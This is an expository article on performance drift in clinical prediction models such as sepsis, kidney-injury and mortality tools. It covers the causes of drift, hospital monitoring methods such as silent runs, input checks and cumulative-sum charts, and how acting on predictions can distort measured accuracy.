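Yang and colleagues conclude that the new codes were a major cause of decline in the models with Epic-like inputs. Their figures support this only for the recurrent network. The logistic regression's performance fell by 0.08 whether or not it had the codes, and they don't explain why the change affected the two models differently. Epic's first sepsis model was also a logistic regression, so the recurrent network, which fell to 0.525, resembled it less.

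Some of the remaining apparent loss of accuracy may come from a change in when doctors ordered tests, with no change in the illness. Over the years, staff took fewer samples for microbiology in a patient's first ten hours of intensive care, and screening tests for the resistant bacterium MRSA fell by 86%. The outcome label depended on these samples, so a later sample could mean a later recorded onset. The average recorded onset moved from 9 hours after admission to 12.

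These results don't measure how Epic's or Dascena's products performed. The replicas used approximate inputs from one hospital's intensive care units, and the researchers never retrained them on data from newer patients, as a hospital could have done.

### Two German hospitals with stable models

Drift is not inevitable, at least over a few years. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested models of sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on about 370,000 stored cases from two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. The researchers trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital, then tested it on patients treated from 2018 or 2019 to 2021. The corresponding author works for Dedalus, a health software company.

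All six AUCs were at least 0.89 in every year, and none changed significantly between years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, most clearly at Nürtingen, but not for kidney injury. Net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, also did not differ significantly between years, so the researchers concluded that the calibration shifts had not affected the models' clinical usefulness.

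If the sepsis model had been in use at Nürtingen, it would have flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was no more common. The increase began before the pandemic, and the researchers suspect it came from the growing amount of data in each patient's record.

Net benefit hardly changes with such an increase because the alert threshold was so low. By setting the threshold at a predicted risk of about 2.7%, a hospital accepts about 36 false alerts for each correct one. At that ratio, five extra false alerts per 100 patients count about as much as missing one of the roughly 12 septic patients among every 700 people treated. A hospital with fewer nurses to answer alerts could reasonably give false alerts more weight.

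The design also favoured stability, because the researchers discarded early years in which staff had probably recorded too few cases of delirium and equalised the event rates between years before comparing net benefit. In the VA data, a changing event rate was closely linked to overprediction. The German results are good evidence that a model can keep ranking patients well for three or four years, including a pandemic, but weaker evidence that it needs no attention in that time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a similar time scale in a study of 1.83 million stored discharge records from Maryland. The study's models for predicting hospital deaths remained effective for more than a year after training, then gradually declined.

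### What a change in patient mix can explain

The mix of patients changed in most of these studies, which is an obvious explanation for drift. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) helps to test this explanation by arguing on theoretical grounds that a change in mix should affect either discrimination or calibration, but usually not both. Which one it affects depends on whether the model's inputs are causes or effects of the outcome.

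A prognostic model predicts a future event from characteristics that help to cause it, such as age and diabetes. Suppose low-risk patients have a 5% chance of the event, high-risk patients have a 20% chance, and the model predicts both risks correctly. If the share of high-risk patients falls from 20% to 5%, each prediction is still right, so calibration remains perfect. But the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.57, because more patients now have the same score and the scores are less able to distinguish those who will have the event from those who won't.

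A diagnostic model's inputs are effects of a disease the patient already has. A sign might appear in 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. When 20% of patients have the disease, someone with the sign has a 67% chance of having it. If that share falls to 5%, the chance drops to 30%. A model that still predicts 67% is then badly calibrated, but its AUC is unchanged because the sign is as common as before within each group.

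Calibration depends on P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of the outcome *Y* given the inputs *X*, and discrimination depends on P(*X* | *Y*), the distribution of the inputs given the outcome. A shift in the mix of patients changes P(*X*) but not P(*Y* | *X*) for a prognostic model, and P(*Y*) but not P(*X* | *Y*) for a diagnostic model.

The evidence for this in practice is limited. Using a published review of cardiovascular models, van Amsterdam compared AUCs in 1,170 validation studies with the models' original AUCs. The variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the review had no usable calibration figures.

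By this argument, patient mix was probably not the main cause of the drift in the VA's kidney-injury models. The models were prognostic, so a change in mix should have left calibration intact but could have changed the AUC. Instead, calibration worsened and the AUC stayed about the same. The patients had also become older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, which would ordinarily raise the rate of kidney injury, but the rate fell. More likely, the risk had fallen for patients with the same recorded characteristics, because of better care, changes in recording or something the models did not measure.

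This inference may not hold, because the theory guarantees stable calibration only if the model was perfectly calibrated to begin with. If a regression was slightly wrong about some kinds of patient from the start, an increase in those patients would make its average error larger. That may be why the VA's regressions drifted more. In the mortality study, Davis found that random forests, neural networks and the penalised regression were less susceptible to drift from changes in patient mix. Some inputs may also have been early signs of a kidney injury that had already begun, which would make the models partly diagnostic.

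The case is stronger for EuroSCORE, because a later study reported predictions and deaths by age group. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers a complete national series of operations from 2002 to 2016. Among patients aged 80 and over, the average predicted risk rose only slightly, from 14.2% to 15.0%, while the share who died in hospital halved, from 8.9% to 4.4%. These patients were no healthier by the score's measure, so their better survival must have come from something the score doesn't measure, most plausibly better surgery and aftercare.

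Sepsis models are closer to diagnosis because they use signs such as fever and a fast heart rate, which are effects of an infection. A change in patients could therefore disrupt the models' alerts without much effect on how well they rank patients by risk, as seems to have happened with Epic's model in 2020.

### Finding the cause of a decline

An analyst can check the inputs first, because this doesn't require waiting for outcomes. A broken input usually appears as an abrupt jump in one measurement, or in several from the same source, on a date that matches a change in software or coding. At Beth Israel, the old codes for nine chronic conditions stopped appearing in October 2015. A real change in patients is unlikely to have removed diabetes and heart failure from the records in the same month without also changing ages and blood pressures.

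To measure how much of the decline a suspect input caused, one can retrain the model on the same old records without that input, as Yang and colleagues did. Kolla and colleagues tried this with the inputs they suspected of causing drift in the veterans' score. It made no difference, as one would expect if the main cause was a fall in the event rate.

When the patient population changes, many inputs tend to shift together, and so does the average predicted risk. Hospitals can check a prognostic model by grouping patients by predicted risk and comparing each group's event rate with the prediction. If patients with a predicted risk of 10% still have the event 10% of the time, the model's probabilities are still right despite the change in population. A lower AUC may then reflect that the new patients are more alike. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median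 AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for the difference in patients raised it to 0.68, so patient mix accounted for about a third of the fall.

For a diagnostic model, the analyst would instead compare the scores of recent confirmed cases with those of earlier ones, and do the same for patients without the disease. If both sets of scores look the same as before, only the frequency of the disease has changed.

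Slow drift in the relationship between inputs and outcome is harder to see, because every input may look normal. It appears as a widening gap between predicted and observed rates among patients with similar scores. Refitting the model on successive years can show which weights have changed. Hickey, Grant and colleagues did this for heart operations in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (2013). They found that the extra risk from an urgent operation had stayed fairly stable, but poor function of the heart's main pumping chamber and surgery on the thoracic aorta had become less dangerous than the original model assumed. Better treatment of particular patients could produce that pattern, while a coding fault would be unlikely to.

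A change in how outcomes are labelled can look like slow drift. At the heart centre in Bad Oeynhausen, recorded delirium rose while staff were working hard to recognise it, so a model trained on the earlier records would have seemed to underpredict. One safeguard is to also compare predictions with an outcome that depends less on recording habits, such as death or a laboratory result. The German researchers' kidney-injury models stayed calibrated, while their models that relied on discharge codes did not. The researchers suspect this is because the kidney-injury labels followed a rule based on laboratory values.

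Several causes can also occur together. Clinicians told Yang and colleagues that Beth Israel's sampling habits may have changed because of hospital acquisitions and partnerships, which had also altered the patient population. An analyst could check the tool's performance separately on the kinds of patients the hospital had always treated. If it had declined for them too, that would point to the new habits or the new codes rather than the new patients.

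## Detecting that a deployed model has changed

Most of what researchers know about drift comes from looking back over years of stored records. But a hospital needs to notice a change while staff are still acting on the scores, often before it knows which patients had the event the tool predicts. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a plan for surveillance after launch for only 9% of the AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

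A hospital that writes its own plan can use six main checks. The table lists them in roughly the order a hospital would set them up.

| Check | What it can catch | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run before launch | Faulty data feeds, accuracy below that on stored records | Before any patient is affected | How staff respond to alerts, and anything that changes later |
| Log of software and coding changes | Planned changes to tests, codes and databases | Before the change takes effect | Changes nobody reports, and gradual ones |
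| Daily checks on inputs, scores and alerts | Dead feeds, altered units, surges in alerts | Hours to days | A new relationship between inputs and outcome |
| Accuracy and calibration | Lost accuracy, whatever the cause | Weeks to months after the outcomes are known | Small losses where events are few |
| The same by patient group | Losses that the average hides | Usually longer still | Groups that the record does not identify |
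| Reports from staff | Too many alerts, or useless ones | Days to weeks | Cases that triggered no alert |

The fastest checks need no outcome labels, so they can't measure accuracy.

### The silent run and the baseline

In a silent run, the model scores live patients but nobody sees the scores. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford Health Care ran twelve models this way for five weeks in early 2023. When a clinician ordered a blood test, the models predicted whether the results would be abnormal. All twelve had a lower AUC on live patients than on stored records from 2015 to 2021, typically by about 0.05. The calcium model's AUC fell by only 0.01, while the sodium model's fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

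The team offers several possible reasons. Patients or medical practice may have changed since 2021. Some data that the stored record shows as available at a given moment may not have reached the live system by then. The models were also trained on a research database, and errors may have arisen when the team matched each item in it to its equivalent in the live record. The study doesn't separate these causes, but a hospital could do so by scoring the same weeks twice, once from the live feed and once from the research database. Since the patients would be the same, any gap between the two sets of scores would have to come from the data.

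Corbin and colleagues advise hospitals to base the decision to launch on results from the silent run. Those results are also the right baseline for later checks. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Every hour it estimates which patients on the general medicine ward are likely to die in hospital or need intensive care. The developers chose an alert threshold at which 40% of alerts would have been right for past patients, counting moves to a higher-care unit or to palliative care as events too. In the silent run, 31% of alerts were right, and in the first 19 months of live use, 27% were. Of the 13-percentage-point gap between the original target and live use, 9 points were already present before launch.

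The AUC for death or intensive care was 0.79 in the silent run and 0.76 in live use, which the team describes as consistent. But when the team counted only death and intensive care as events, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 17% in the silent run to 26% in live use. The silent run is an uncertain baseline because it covered five months, or roughly 1,700 admissions at the ward's rate of about 4,000 a year, and included the first wave of Covid-19. Pou-Prom and colleagues note that there is still no framework for deciding how long a silent run should last.

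The silent run also exposed problems unrelated to the model's formula. The hospital replaced its test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, so the developers had to rescale the new results. They also stopped using medication records and nurses' notes because the database connections were unreliable, and this did not reduce performance. They had planned to run the model silently for four months but added six because of the pandemic. The hospital had moved patients and created new care teams, and the software still had to identify the right patients and alert the right staff.

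### A log of upstream changes

Someone at St. Michael's knew the date of the troponin change in advance. Someone at Beth Israel also knew the date of the October 2015 switch in diagnosis codes in advance, and that switch made one of the replica sepsis models in the study by Yang and colleagues perform much worse. Hospitals can use such knowledge by keeping a log of planned changes to tests, codes and databases, alongside a list of the inputs each model uses. At Beth Israel, the log and list would have flagged the codes for nine chronic conditions before the switch affected any scores. In Toronto, hospital IT staff and clinicians joined the developers at weekly meetings during the silent run, so news of a change could reach the people who maintained the model.

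Automatic detection cannot replace the log. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a shift detector on stored records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals had upgraded their troponin tests in 2015, but the detector found no shift. It compared the outputs of a model that predicted death, rather than each of the model's 91 inputs. The new tests may have had little effect on the predictions, or an effect too small to detect. Either way, the maintainers would have learned of the change only from a person or a log.

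### Daily checks on inputs, scores and alerts

The simplest daily check is whether the software ran. CHARTwatch emails its developers whenever a script fails. If it can't fetch new data, it can use data up to three hours old. In its first 584 days, it was out of service for 52.5 hours, 32.5 of them unplanned.

An email of this kind reveals a crash within an hour or so, but a feed can fail without causing a crash. When a measurement is missing, CHARTwatch uses the patient's previous value, or an average if there is none. If the laboratory feed stopped, the system would keep producing plausible scores from old results. A hospital therefore needs to count missing values before the software fills them in.

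Data cleaning can hide faults in the same way. The CHARTwatch training data included a body temperature of 6,932 °C, so the developers limited every measurement to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of past values. If a laboratory began reporting a test in units that made every result a thousand times larger, this step would give every patient tested the same high but believable value. A check for impossible values would find the error at once, but only if it ran on the raw results.

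Analysts can also compare the recent distribution of each input, and of the scores, with the baseline. A common tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The result can depend on the length of the period they compare. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one block, but they found one in April 2020 when they used a 14-day rolling window. Shorter windows catch brief changes but contain fewer patients, so they are noisier.

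Checking one input at a time also cannot detect a change in how inputs vary together, a weakness that Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) mention in their review of monitoring methods, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*. For instance, fever and a rapid heart rate could stop occurring in the same patients while each remained as common as before.

Alert counts work best where there are many alerts. In spring 2020, the share of patients who would have triggered an Epic sepsis alert at 24 hospitals more than doubled in six weeks, and a daily count would have made that obvious. CHARTwatch sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day and none on 56 of the 584 days, so one day without an alert means little. If days are independent, the chance of three given days in a row all passing without an alert is about 1 in 1,100, so a complete failure to send alerts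 should become clear after about three days. If the number of alerts merely halved, the hospital would probably need several weeks to distinguish this from chance.

### Why changed inputs need not mean lost accuracy

A check on inputs can raise an alarm when the model's performance has not changed. A hospital may admit more elderly patients whose risks the model estimates correctly, or change a test that barely affects the model's predictions. More dangerously, the check can miss a real failure. If treatment improves, patients with the same recorded characteristics may become less likely to die, as happened with EuroSCORE. The model then overestimates their risk, although every input looks normal. Andersen and colleagues call the relationship between these indirect signals and actual performance highly unpredictable.

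For this reason, Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to test for a change in the data and for a loss of accuracy separately. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the distributions of the data before and after launch, and *M*₀ and *M*₁ the model's accuracy in the two periods, by whatever measure the hospital chooses. Each test starts from a hypothesis that it rejects only on strong evidence:

data: *p*₀ = *p*₁

accuracy: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ

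In the accuracy hypothesis, τ is the largest loss the hospital will tolerate. If a hospital had set τ at 0.05, the drop in CHARTwatch's AUC from 0.79 to 0.76 would not have counted as a failure. The data hypothesis has no such margin, so with enough patients a test will reject it over a trivial difference. Dolin and colleagues also describe a test against a fixed minimum, which is useful because a hospital that reset its baseline every year could accept a series of small losses that added up to a large one.

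Passing the accuracy test does not by itself show that a model has sustained its performance, although Dolin and colleagues say the test is particularly useful for demonstrating this. With few labels, a test will rarely reject any hypothesis, so a model could pass simply because the hospital had collected little data. To show that accuracy has held up, the hospital should reverse the hypothesis and assume that the loss exceeds τ until the evidence rules that out.

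They also propose testing accuracy once the hospital detects a change in the data. This saves effort, but it is risky if the hospital looks only at inputs, because a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome would never trigger the test. Accuracy checks therefore need their own schedule.

The stored records from Toronto show that an input alarm can still be worth following up. At one hospital, the detector found shifts after changes in how many BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) staff ran. The model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease dropped by 0.12. The size of that drop is doubtful because Subasri and colleagues calculated its uncertainty from five training runs with different starting weights, a method that does not account for the small number of patients in some diagnosis groups.

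### Measuring accuracy with fewer labels

A model's accuracy can't be checked until cases are labelled, which may require someone to read charts. Stanford's DEPLOYR software avoids some of this work by storing each prediction and later searching the record for the outcome, such as whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days. This works for outcomes that the record states plainly, but it is harder for sepsis and for the reading of scans. According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), most monitoring of AI in radiology still relies on people labelling a small number of past cases by hand.

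A small number of cases gives only a rough estimate of the share a tool catches. If a hospital reviews 100 patients with sepsis and finds that the tool caught 60, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten percentage points either way.

Hospitals can detect changes earlier by monitoring an outcome that arrives sooner. Andersen and colleagues cite a proposal to monitor a model of 30-day mortality by its ability to predict death within five days. This shortens the wait by 25 days but doesn't measure how well the model predicts later deaths. A substitute label can also drift even when patients' health doesn't change. Billing codes are plentiful and easy to obtain, but a change in coding rules can alter the number of recorded cases almost at once, as happened with severe sepsis in the United States.

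Another approach is to choose which charts to review. Dolin and colleagues suggest starting with the patients about whom the model is least certain, since errors are more likely there. These cases are harder than average, so their raw error rate would make the model look worse than it is. The analyst therefore needs a statistical test that accounts for the selection. Dolin and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, that provides such tests.

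Hospitals can also use fewer labels by examining results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is clear. The threshold for an alarm must then be stricter than for a single test. An analyst who ran an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each of ten independent batches would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

Stanford HAI describes a method that needs no labels. Five additional models examine each brain scan that a commercial product has checked for bleeding, and the level of agreement indicates how far to trust the product's answer. The hospital doesn't need access to the product's internal workings. But if a new scanner produced images that misled all six models in the same way, they would agree on the wrong answer.

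### The cumulative-sum chart

Once labels arrive regularly, the hospital has to decide when a bad week is more than chance. With a control chart, it sets the rule for deciding in advance. Suppose a model's predicted risks add up to 100 expected events a week. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the true rate then falls to 90 a week, the model is overpredicting by about a ninth.

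The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single week is more than three standard deviations from the mean, either below 70 or above 130. If the true rate is 90, each week has only a 2.3% chance of falling below 70, so the alarm takes about 44 weeks on average.

A cumulative-sum chart is faster because it adds up small shortfalls. Each week, the analyst takes the shortfall from 100, subtracts an allowance of 5, and adds the result to a running total that can never go below zero:

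*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (100 − *x*ₜ) − 5),

where *x*ₜ is the number of events in week *t*. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds 50. While the model is right, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. Once the true rate is 90, the total grows by an average of 5 a week. The table shows an invented series of this kind.

| Week | Events | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
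| 1 | 92 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 84 | 11 | 14 |
| 3 | 103 | −8 | 6 |
| 4 | 88 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 96 | −1 | 12 |
| 6 | 74 | 21 | 33 |
| 7 | 93 | 2 | 35 |
| 8 | 87 | 8 | 43 |
| 9 | 95 | 0 | 43 |
| 10 | 80 | 15 | 58 (alarm) |

No week fell below 70, so the simpler rule would not have raised an alarm. In practice, analysts keep a second total for weeks with too many events.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average time to an alarm for both methods. The following figures apply those averages to this example.

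| True weekly rate | Weeks to alarm, three-deviation rule | Weeks to alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change) | 370 | 465 |
| 95 | 155 | 38 |
| 90 | 44 | 10 |
| 80 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 70 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects small changes much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, so analysts often use both. The allowance is half the size of the change that the hospital most wants to catch. The limit determines how often false alarms occur. With a limit of 50, there is about one every nine years. Lowering it to 40 would shorten the average wait for an alarm at a true rate of 90 from about ten weeks to eight, but false alarms would occur about every three years.

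A hospital rarely runs only one chart, so false alarms add up even if each chart produces just one every three years. If a hospital kept a daily chart for each of the 66 features in Epic's second sepsis model, and each chart gave a false alarm every 465 days, the hospital would have about one false alarm a week. Andersen and colleagues describe a proposal to combine inputs before charting them, which reduces the number of charts but makes it harder to tell which input has changed.

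The delay before labels arrive adds to the ten weeks. For a model that predicts death within 30 days, the total is more than 14 weeks, and for a 90-day outcome, such as the one the veterans' risk score predicts, it is about 23. Detection takes much longer at small hospitals. A ward that expects five events a week needs 20 weeks to reach 100, so a chart with the same settings would take about four years to detect the same 10% fall.

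For rare events it makes more sense to update the chart after each patient, so that a cluster of deaths can raise an alarm before the end of the week. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons' results, gives a suitable formula. To detect a rise in the death rate from θ₀ to θ₁, the analyst adds ln(θ₁/θ₀) for each death and ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) for each survivor, again never letting the total fall below zero. If the rates are 10% and 15%, a death adds 0.41 and a survivor subtracts 0.06.

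A chart of total events shows only whether the predictions are right on average. A model could lose all ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients while the total stayed at 100, so the hospital needs a separate chart for the AUC or the share of correct alerts. The event count can also fall because staff record fewer cases, or because they act on the alerts and prevent some events.

### Finding the patients for whom accuracy fell

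A small drop in a model's average accuracy can hide a large drop for some patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a readmission model that is right for 85% of patients at one hospital and 83% at another. If the whole loss fell on a tenth of the patients, accuracy in that group would have dropped by 20 points, yet few hospitals would worry about a two-point drop in the average.

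One remedy is to repeat every accuracy check by age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis, as Stanford's monitoring dashboard does for demographic groups. Each group has fewer events, so changes take longer to detect. If a tenth of the patients in the control-chart example had their own chart, with ten expected events a week, it would take about two years to show a 10% fall at the same settings. A fall by half would show up in five or six weeks, so group charts are useful mainly for detecting large failures.

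Fixed categories also miss losses that affect an unexpected combination of patients, such as older people on a particular drug. Singh and colleagues designed a method called SHIFT to search for these. The hospital first sets a minimum group size and a tolerable loss, so that the search ignores tiny groups and trivial changes. SHIFT then divides the increase in a group's average error into two parts. Let *Z*₀ be the model's average error, in the old data, for patients with given inputs, and *Z*₁ the same in the new data. For a group *A*,

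increase in error = (E₁[*Z*₀ | *A*] − E₀[*Z*₀ | *A*]) + E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀ | *A*],

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new patients. The part in round brackets is the increase that comes from having more patients of a kind the model always found difficult. The remainder comes from larger errors on patients with the same inputs as before. For each part, SHIFT tests whether any sufficiently large group has exceeded the tolerable loss. If one has, SHIFT tests which variables could account for it.

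This can guide the repair. If a hospital finds that errors rose only among patients whose diagnoses it now records differently, it can correct that input and leave the model unchanged for everyone else. The search for explanations is the weak point, because SHIFT keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out. A small dataset may therefore leave many candidates, and Singh and colleagues expect a human expert to choose between them.

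Dolin and colleagues propose another way to find local failures: testing for any change in the joint distribution of patients' characteristics and the correctness of the model's predictions for them. Unlike SHIFT, this test doesn't allow for a tolerable loss. Any change in the mix of patients could also set it off, even if the model remained as accurate as before in every group. The test can therefore confuse a change in patients with a decline in accuracy, which separate tests were meant to prevent.

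No method can define a group by something the hospital did not record. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of a tool that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. Its makers may have validated it on images from many sites, but a clinic with poorer equipment may use it on a much narrower range of images. If nobody records image quality, the clinic's results may worsen, and no recorded category will explain why.

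### Reports from staff

Staff notice problems that the usual statistics do not measure. In Toronto, staff told the CHARTwatch team that a few patients were triggering very many alerts. The ward had a median of two alerts a day, so the daily total would hardly have revealed this. The system already waited 48 hours before repeating an alert for the same patient, and in March 2022 the developers also silenced all alerts for a patient after the fifth.

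Someone needs to review these reports. For CHARTwatch, a committee of physicians, nurses and the lead data scientist met weekly during the pilot and early use, and monthly afterwards. It reviewed the reports along with sensitivity, the share of alerts that were correct and the number of alerts. Monthly meetings are enough for slow drift, but a surge like Michigan's in 2020 would need a faster review.

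The committee also tracked how often staff followed an alert with the recommended checks of vital signs over the next 24 hours. The rate rose from an average of 65% in the first months to 74% in early 2022. A hospital can calculate this rate without outcome labels, and a sudden fall could be an early sign that staff had stopped trusting the alerts. It could equally mean that the ward was short of nurses, so someone would have to ask the staff why the rate fell.

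### What hospitals have tried in live use

CHARTwatch is one of the better-documented live tools on which a hospital has run most of these checks. University of Toronto (2024) reported that unanticipated deaths on the ward fell by 26% after its introduction. The study behind this figure was not randomised. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a comparison of 13,649 general medicine admissions, from before and after the launch, with 8,470 admissions to specialty units that did not use the alerts. The study evaluated the alerts together with the care that followed, so it cannot show how much the monitoring contributed. Everyone who wrote the earlier account of CHARTwatch holds shares in a health AI company.

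There is little evidence from other hospitals. Andersen and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2023 and found 39 sources that described a specific way to monitor clinical AI. Only nine reported testing or using the method in patient care. A third of the sources were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Most used familiar measures such as sensitivity and gave little reason for choosing them. Three discussed monitoring by patient group, and only one of those reported doing it in practice. The only official guideline the review found seemed to assume that labels would be freely available.

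The newer methods have not yet been shown to work on a hospital ward. Subasri and colleagues simulated live monitoring by replaying stored records day by day. Singh and colleagues tested SHIFT on simulations and existing datasets, where the corrections it suggested improved performance. Stanford HAI reports results from testing its five-model check on a large collection of brain scans. Dolin and colleagues propose a framework but did not try it on a deployed tool. They exclude large language models from it, partly because the same prompt can produce different outputs.

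## Measuring accuracy when the tool changes the outcome

Hospitals use prediction tools to help staff prevent the predicted events, so a successful tool can look inaccurate. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 400 of whom would have the event without treatment. Staff treat all 1,000, and the treatment prevents half of the events. The record then shows 200 events, so the share of alerts counted as correct falls from 40% to 20%. The other 800 alerts count as false alarms, although 200 of those patients avoided the event because they were treated. The record doesn't distinguish these 200 patients from the 600 who would not have had the event even without treatment.

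An analyst who compared the predictions with these outcomes would conclude that the model overestimated risk by a factor of two, and might retrain it on the recent records. The retrained model would predict a 20% risk for similar patients. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, the alerts stop, staff no longer treat these patients, and their risk goes back to 40%. Retraining on those new records brings the alerts back. The cycle could repeat indefinitely, with 200 extra events per 1,000 patients whenever the alerts are off.

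When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes or records used to measure its accuracy. Researchers call this a feedback effect, or performativity. It can lower measured accuracy or raise it, as when a sepsis alert prompts the orders that are used to label a patient as having sepsis. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with readmission models, where a hospital may be more willing to readmit an emergency patient because the model earlier gave that patient a high score.

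### Retraining on records the model has changed

Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when hospitals train models on such records. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and models that predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains the three simulated scenarios, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the results.

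| What the simulated hospital did | Result |
|---|---|
| Used a mortality model, then retrained it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Used a kidney-injury model, then built a new mortality model | The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

A loss of specificity means more false alarms for patients who would have survived anyway. The new mortality model did worse because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. Its training records therefore included patients who had looked likely to die but survived, and the records didn't show that an earlier alert had helped them. A hospital could easily make this mistake, since the people building a new model may not know which other tools staff were using when they made the records.

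The size of these losses depends on how often the simulated staff followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked, so they are not estimates of losses in real hospitals. But the losses do show that retraining, the standard response to drift, can make a model worse. Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking which patients a model's predictions have affected. ACP Internist adds that most of the proposed remedies rely on this information.

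### How a harmful policy can raise the AUC

A harmful tool can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

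To see the effect on the AUC, suppose there are 500 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours but does not change it for slow-growing ones.

| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when the model guides treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour (500 patients) | 300 | 300 |
| Fast-growing tumour (500 patients) | 200 | 100 |
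| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When a model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in an earlier version of the paper. Here the model predicts survival, so sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, which rises from 300 out of 500 to 300 out of 400. Specificity is the share of those who died who had fast-growing tumours, which rises from 300 out of 500 to 400 out of 600. The model ranks patients better because 100 more patients with a poor prognosis have died.

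The same formula gives the opposite result for the 1,000 flagged patients at the start of this section. Suppose the hospital also has 9,000 patients without an alert, and 2% of them have the event. The AUC would be 0.81 if staff ignored the alerts and 0.72 if they acted on them. A hospital that allowed the AUC to fall by at most 0.05 would count the tool as failing, although it had prevented 200 events.

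Interpreting a change in the AUC therefore requires knowing which patients the hospital was treating before it deployed the tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out the possible cases.

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
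| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table works because the model changes the treatment of only one group, so any change in the AUC must come from that group's outcomes. Radiotherapy is in the top row. An alert that brings treatment to previously untreated high-risk patients is in the bottom row, where a falling AUC is a good sign. In a numerical experiment that varied the size of the treatment effect, harmful policies that kept or raised the AUC appeared even when the effects were not extreme, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

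Calibration has a related problem. For any kind of patient,

change in event rate = change in the share treated × effect of treatment on risk.

In the opening example, no patients are treated before deployment and all are treated afterwards, which lowers their risk by 20 percentage points. A prediction of 40% that was correct before deployment is then too high. A model can stay calibrated only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment did not change or it had no effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

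That conclusion goes slightly too far. Stable calibration shows that a tool has not changed how often the predicted event occurs, but the tool may still have saved patients or staff some trouble. If the cancer centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, but 500 people would have avoided the side effects.

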